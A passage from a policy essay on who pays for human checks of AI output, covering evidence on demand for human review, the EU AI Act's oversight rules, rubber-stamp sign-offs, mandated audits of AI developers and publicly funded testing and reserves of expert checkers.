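Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge tried to separate these motives in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In one experiment, they offered students a stress assessment by either a person or a computer, and described both as equally accurate. About 40 per cent signed up for the person, compared with 27 per cent for the computer. In another experiment, participants were willing to pay less for automated care. People seemed to resist mainly because they believed a machine would overlook what was unique about them. The resistance disappeared when AI only supported a human who made the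 decision.

Customers may value a human reviewer for reasons unrelated to how many errors the reviewer catches. Similarly, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly.

Better evidence that people want accuracy comes from RadNet, a chain of imaging centres in the United States. It offered women an AI reading of their mammogram, in addition to the radiologist's, for $40, which insurance did not cover. If the AI and the radiologist disagreed, a second specialist looked at the images. Of the roughly 747,000 women in a one-year analysis presented in December 2024, 36 per cent paid. They were presumably not paying for human contact, since patients seldom meet the people who read their scans.

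Cancer detection was 43 per cent higher among the women who paid. The researchers attributed about half of this to the programme and the rest to higher-risk women being more likely to enrol. They worked for RadNet's own AI subsidiary, and the study was not randomised. Still, more than a third of customers paid for a second opinion whose value they couldn't judge, though 64 per cent declined it even at $40.

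TurboTax customers can pay more to ask a tax expert questions and have the expert review their return or prepare all of it. Intuit's revenue from these services rose 47 per cent to about $2 billion in its 2025 financial year, roughly two fifths of TurboTax's total revenue. These customers are paying for convenience and reassurance as well as any gain in accuracy, and the expert works for the company that sells the software.

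Translation is a closer match to human review of AI. Clients can buy a raw machine translation, one that a human translator has corrected, or one that a translator has written from scratch. A corrected translation usually costs less than a fully human one. An international standard from 2017 sets out what a full correction requires. Many clients cannot read the language they are paying for, and most never meet the translator, so they are probably paying for accuracy. But the translation agency chooses who corrects the text, and clients who cannot read it cannot tell how carefully it was corrected.

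Customers can't tell from a "human-reviewed" label how carefully a contract was reviewed. Suppose they pay $60 extra for the label, and a proper review costs the seller $50 while a glance costs $5. The seller earns $10 from the proper review and $55 from the glance. As competition lowers the extra charge, sellers who review properly are the first to lose money. The label can therefore preserve reviewers' jobs even if they stop looking for errors.

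A seller could find out what its customers want by offering some a conversation with a person who does not check the work, and others a thorough check by someone they never meet. If customers pay only for the conversation, their money will support friendly advisers but not necessarily people who can spot a faulty clause.

### Where private money is likely to run out

The four groups differ in how much they lose from an error, how soon they discover it and whether they can use other people's checks.

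| Payer | Size of its loss | When it learns of an error | Can it free-ride? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Lost sales, usually small for one hidden error | Quickly on scored tasks, slowly on others | Partly, through public tests and rivals' answers |
| Insurer | The claim, possibly thousands at once | When someone claims, perhaps years later | Yes, if it learns a rival's test results |
| Lender or large investor | Much of a loan or investment | At default or when a scandal breaks | A large lender hardly, a small shareholder easily |
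| Customer | Often the largest loss in a single case | Often never | Not for its own case, but easily for a system's error rate |

Private clients pay for human verification most reliably when they could lose a lot from an error, would discover it soon, and need an answer about their own case. A company about to sign a $50 million contract will probably still pay a lawyer to read it. Measuring how often a widely used AI system gets ordinary contracts wrong is much harder to fund, because each user has little at stake, disputes may come ten years later, and everyone else could use the results without paying for them.

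An insurer or trade association could collect the money. The hundred companies in the earlier example could split the $600,000 test at $6,000 each, and the association could deter free riders by showing the result only to members. But then the people who sign contracts with those members still wouldn't know how often the system is wrong.

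## Human checks required by law or funded by the public

A government can use taxes or a levy to make everyone who benefits from a test of an AI system pay for it, then publish the result without discouraging people from paying for the next test. It can also require a company to buy checks that mainly protect other people. In the earlier example, a company that bore a tenth of the loss from a faulty contract would not pay $200 for a check that prevented $500 of harm. A government can also send inspectors to look for errors that never lead to a complaint or an insurance claim.

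States create demand for human checks in three ways. They can require a qualified person to sign off on an AI system's output before anyone acts on it, require a company to let outsiders audit its systems or procedures, or pay for checks themselves. Sign-off can catch an error in a particular scan or contract. An audit usually shows whether a company follows its own rules, and a publicly funded test can show how often a system is wrong.

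### Rules that put a person in charge

The best-known legal text on human oversight of AI is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk. Developers must design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

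Article 14 mostly requires that a person be able to step in. It requires people to check each result only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the law allows exceptions for some police and border work.

These obligations do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which can include medical devices, they start in August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards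 and slow progress in setting up national arrangements for assessing systems. It also relaxes the duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, and now only requires them to take measures that support such learning.

Annex III includes AI that helps judges, but not AI that drafts contracts or prepares accounts for private clients. Most of the professional work discussed so far therefore falls outside Article 14.

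An older American licensing rule does more to keep checkers in practice. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 requires a qualified doctor to interpret every mammogram and to be named in the report. Doctors must interpret at least 240 mammograms under supervision within six months to qualify, and at least 960 every two years to stay qualified. Clinics must also follow up positive results and compare them with biopsy results.

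The rule thus secures a paid job for the reader, a minimum amount of practice and some ground truth. Patients and insurers pay for all three through the price of the scan. But the rule predates modern AI, and a reading counts towards the 960 whether the doctor looked at the scan before or after seeing an AI's answer. The clinic records cancers that the reader missed only if it later hears about them.

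### Whether people can do what the rules require

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies from several countries. Some banned fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green compared these policies with experiments on how people use algorithms and concluded that people largely cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. They follow wrong advice, override right advice, and are bad at telling the two apart.

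Green also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Most of the experiments involved fairly simple tools, such as scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, so the conclusion might not hold for systems that explain their reasoning.

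More recent evidence is mixed. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system about as often as a fair one, although preventing discrimination is one of the main purposes of human oversight in the AI Act.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was more accurate than the AI and to hurt when the AI was more accurate. Margondai, Rader and colleagues caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that most of these experiments predate today's leading models and that their results varied greatly.

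The most encouraging results come from breast screening. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists should read the images. Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. Neither group was screened by AI alone, so the trial shows that AI helped radiologists but not whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

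The screening programme differs from most of the policies Green reviewed. Its readers are specialists who see thousands of images a year, and many of them later learn whether a suspicious spot was cancer. An official who approves benefit decisions may not get that practice or feedback.

### Signing without checking

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. Software picked out claims for tests that did not match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors signed the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

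Cigna disputed the report. It said the software was a simple sorting tool that did not use AI, and that it sped up payment for routine tests patients had already had. But a doctor supervising a tool can stop reading the cases whether or not the tool uses AI. The doctor's time costs the insurer money, and a signature satisfies the rule however long it takes.

The signer has little reason to insist on more time. If the system is right in 99 cases out of 100, a signer who approves everything will also be right in 99 of them. The firm can also benefit from the signature, because it can blame the signer when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

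Long before AI, American engineering boards began disciplining engineers who stamped other people's plans without supervising the work. An engineer may put a professional seal on building plans only after preparing them or having "responsible charge" of the work. To enforce this rule, board members have to ask what the engineer did and know enough engineering to judge the answer.

Courts can also consider whether the person who signs off on a decision really made it. EU data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. The ruling stops a company from escaping the law by adding a person who always agrees, but it does not improve that person's review.

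Airports test their screeners with software that inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A regulator could require hospitals to test the people who review AI reports in the same way, provided that the software removed each planted error before the report reached a patient. A hundred planted errors would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of them from one who catches 20 per cent. Neither Article 14 nor the mammography rule requires such a test.

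### Audits that AI developers have to buy

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. From 2028, it will require yearly audits of developers that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates wanted the same requirement in California and New York, but neither state's final law included it.

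Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made a looser promise, which creates no legal duty, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives the reports. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

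In December the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor" by the end of the year, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

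| | Illinois law | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the findings | Presumably the developer |
| What the auditor may see | Everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents | No terms announced |
| Who sees the findings | The public gets a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The board committee, with no announced duty to publish |
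| What the auditor examines | Whether the developer complies with the law's safety rules | Whether the developer's internal controls work |

In both arrangements the developer chooses its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment that took that choice away. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer to pay more for a favourable report, but its audit provisions do not stop the developer from hiring a different firm the following year. The same threat of replacement gives a company power over the auditor of its accounts.

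The law also bars an auditor if either party has a financial interest in the other, but does not define the term. For example, Anthropic pays the British firm Faculty to examine its models and safeguards, and Faculty belongs to Accenture, which buys Anthropic's services and runs a joint unit with it. Rzeczpospolita's *Firma, która kontroluje Anthopic, jest od niego podwójnie zależna* (2026) therefore describes Faculty as doubly dependent on Anthropic. A court might count a parent company's contracts as a financial interest, but the law's wording leaves room to argue that they are not.

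The strongest part of the Illinois law is the access it gives auditors. METR had no legal right to see its best evidence about Anthropic and could not publish most of it. Auditors under the Illinois law will have a legal right to see such evidence, though the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The developer may also redact trade secrets and security details from the published report if it describes and justifies the redactions. The state also receives the redacted version, although another clause protects any unredacted copy it obtains.

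The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have had such standards for decades, but AI safety has nothing comparable. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Under the accord, companies set their own minimum standards for the controls that auditors will assess, and they must hire the auditors a month before those standards are due.

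Some people in the auditing business want stricter rules. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Both commentators work for firms that would probably gain customers from such rules. But the argument about undercutting is sound, because a company that wants only a certificate will choose the cheapest auditor.

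A patient could not learn from either audit whether to trust an AI's reading of a scan. The Illinois law covers catastrophic risks, defined as a single incident that contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without human supervision, or a model that evades control. A system that misread one scan in a thousand could cause far more than 50 deaths across separate hospitals without meeting this definition.

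### Checks that taxpayers fund

The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023. Its staff test leading models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and try to break the safeguards that developers add. They publish some of the results and give away their testing software. In 2025 the institute said its funding was about £66 million a year, or roughly £1 for each person in the country.

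Because taxpayers fund the institute, a developer cannot cut its budget after a bad result. But the institute has no legal power to demand a model or stop its release, so it relies on developers to cooperate. Anthropic did not submit its latest model in September. The institute may also have a conflict of interest, because it belongs to a government department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain and that signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025.

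The institute mostly employs people who understand AI and security. To measure errors in diagnoses or contracts, a public body would need doctors or lawyers and a set of questions with reliable answers. Catalini and colleagues want policymakers to treat ground truth and verification infrastructure as public goods.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology already runs a public test of face recognition software. It runs developers' software on government photographs that the developers never see, and publishes the error rates. In 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms and found that many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Any police force or airport can use such results without paying for a test. The correct matches are also easy to establish, because government records already show who is in each photograph.

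For decades, readers in British breast screening have regularly worked through sets of difficult mammograms with known outcomes, under a scheme called PERFORMS. A study published in 2023 compared a commercial AI system with 552 human readers on 120 of these cases. At comparable settings, the AI detected 91 per cent of the cancers and the readers detected 90 per cent on average, and their rates of false alarms were also close. The scheme had kept the readers in practice and measured their skill without AI, and it also provided a way to compare the AI with them.

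Repeating this in other fields would require continually collecting new cases, because old ones leak and medicine changes. Law and accounting would also need more expert judgment, because no test comparable to a biopsy can show whether a clause was well drafted.

### Keeping people able to check

A state could also pay to keep experts in practice. Suppose it employed 300 radiologists, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, to read samples of the scans that AI handles. This would cost $150 million a year, which a levy of $1.50 a scan would cover in a country with 100 million scans a year. If each radiologist read 40 scans a day for 220 days a year, and three radiologists read each scan independently, they could check 880,000 scans a year.

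Full-time checkers might lose touch with patients and current treatments. The same budget would instead pay for 1,800 practising radiologists to serve as checkers for two months a year each. They would need a steady supply of cases, because if they were called on only in emergencies, they would lose the skill the reserve is meant to preserve.

No country appears to have created a reserve of experts for checking AI. The closest precedents are in other fields. The US government pays the owners of about 60 merchant ships a yearly retainer, partly so that trained crews will be available in a war. Robbins's proposal for posts in which senior practitioners audit AI has also not been tried as a public programme.

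Governments have more experience paying for training. The US health programme Medicare gives teaching hospitals more than $15 billion a year towards training new doctors, so a hospital that hands routine work to AI still has some reason to take on trainees. Law and accounting firms in the US get no comparable payment. In England, a levy on large employers has helped fund apprentice solicitors and accountants, but since January 2026 the government has largely restricted funding for apprenticeships at that level to people who start before they turn 22.

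The best precedent for paid practice without AI is in aviation. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often because it feared that constant use of autopilots was eroding their skills. Research summarised by Margondai and colleagues suggests that pilots keep their manual skills fairly well but lose more of their ability to notice what is happening, work out what has failed and decide what to do next. Checkers need these skills, so practice should probably include diagnosing faults as well as doing the routine work unaided.

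In medicine, practice without AI could harm patients if the doctor misses something the AI would have spotted. It is safer for the doctor to record an opinion before seeing the AI's answer. The patient gets both readings, the doctor gets immediate feedback, and the hospital learns how often the two disagree. If this took an extra five minutes on each of 1,000 scans a year and a radiologist's time cost $300 an hour, each radiologist's practice would cost $25,000 a year.

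The evidence that doctors need such practice is still limited. Margondai and colleagues report that critics of the colonoscopy study objected that it included only 19 doctors and that the patients examined before AI arrived differed from those examined after. A state could try such practice in some hospitals and compare their doctors' unaided skill with that of doctors elsewhere before requiring it everywhere.

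### The case against mandates

Compulsory checks can cost far more than the harm they prevent. In the earlier example, a $200 check was worth only $10 when 0.1 per cent of AI-drafted contracts contained a serious error. A law requiring that check for every contract would waste $190 per contract. It might also leave some people without help, such as a tenant who would pay $20 for an AI's advice but not $220 for advice with a lawyer's signature, and who might then sign the lease without any. In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, reported that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92 per cent of their substantial civil legal problems.

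Checking a random sample would avoid most of this cost. If lawyers checked one contract in a hundred, the average cost would fall from $200 a contract to $2. Out of a million contracts, they would check 10,000 and find about ten errors, enough to show that the error rate was probably between 0.05 and 0.2 per cent. The errors in the other contracts would remain, but the state would know if errors became more common, and some lawyers would stay in practice.

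Waiting for a human check can also harm patients. The Royal College of Radiologists estimated in 2023 that the UK had about 30 per cent fewer consultant radiologists than it needed. If an AI can read a scan within a minute but the patient waits two weeks for a radiologist to sign the report, the check has to prevent enough errors to outweigh the harm of delaying treatment. A hospital can reduce that harm by acting on urgent findings at once and reviewing them afterwards.

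Professions also gain from mandates whether or not the checks work. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that US workers with an occupational licence earned about 18 per cent more than similar workers without one. Some states require a doctor to supervise nurse practitioners, which is a form of sign-off. In 2016 Kleiner and colleagues found that a routine child check-up cost 3 to 16 per cent less in states without this requirement, and they found no effect on infant mortality or the price of malpractice insurance.

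That weakens the case for having doctors supervise AI, but both measures of quality are crude. Few medical errors lead to malpractice claims, and a routine check-up rarely affects whether a child survives. David Chan and Yiqun Chen studied harder cases in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. They found that patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed longer and had more avoidable hospital admissions afterwards than patients treated by doctors. The value of extra training seems to depend on how difficult the case is. Higher pay also has some value if it persuades people to spend ten years learning to check.

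The most serious objection applies where the human is less accurate than the AI. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for those who had only ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The trial used only a few cases, and GPT-4 received them neatly summarised, but it suggests that doctors can have access to better advice and make little use of it.

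A law that gives doctors the final say over an AI's answers could add errors. If the AI were wrong in 5 per cent of cases, and doctors corrected 40 per cent of its wrong answers but changed 4 per cent of its right ones, the error rate would rise to 6.8 per cent.

A law can require a human check without giving the checker the final decision. It could require the doctor to record any disagreement and send the case to a specialist or for another test, much as RadNet sent disputed mammograms to a second reader. Legislators could also make a sign-off rule expire unless tests showed that reviewers still corrected more errors than they caused. These tests need cases with known answers, so a government would have to pay for some of the public testing described above before it could safely repeal the rule.
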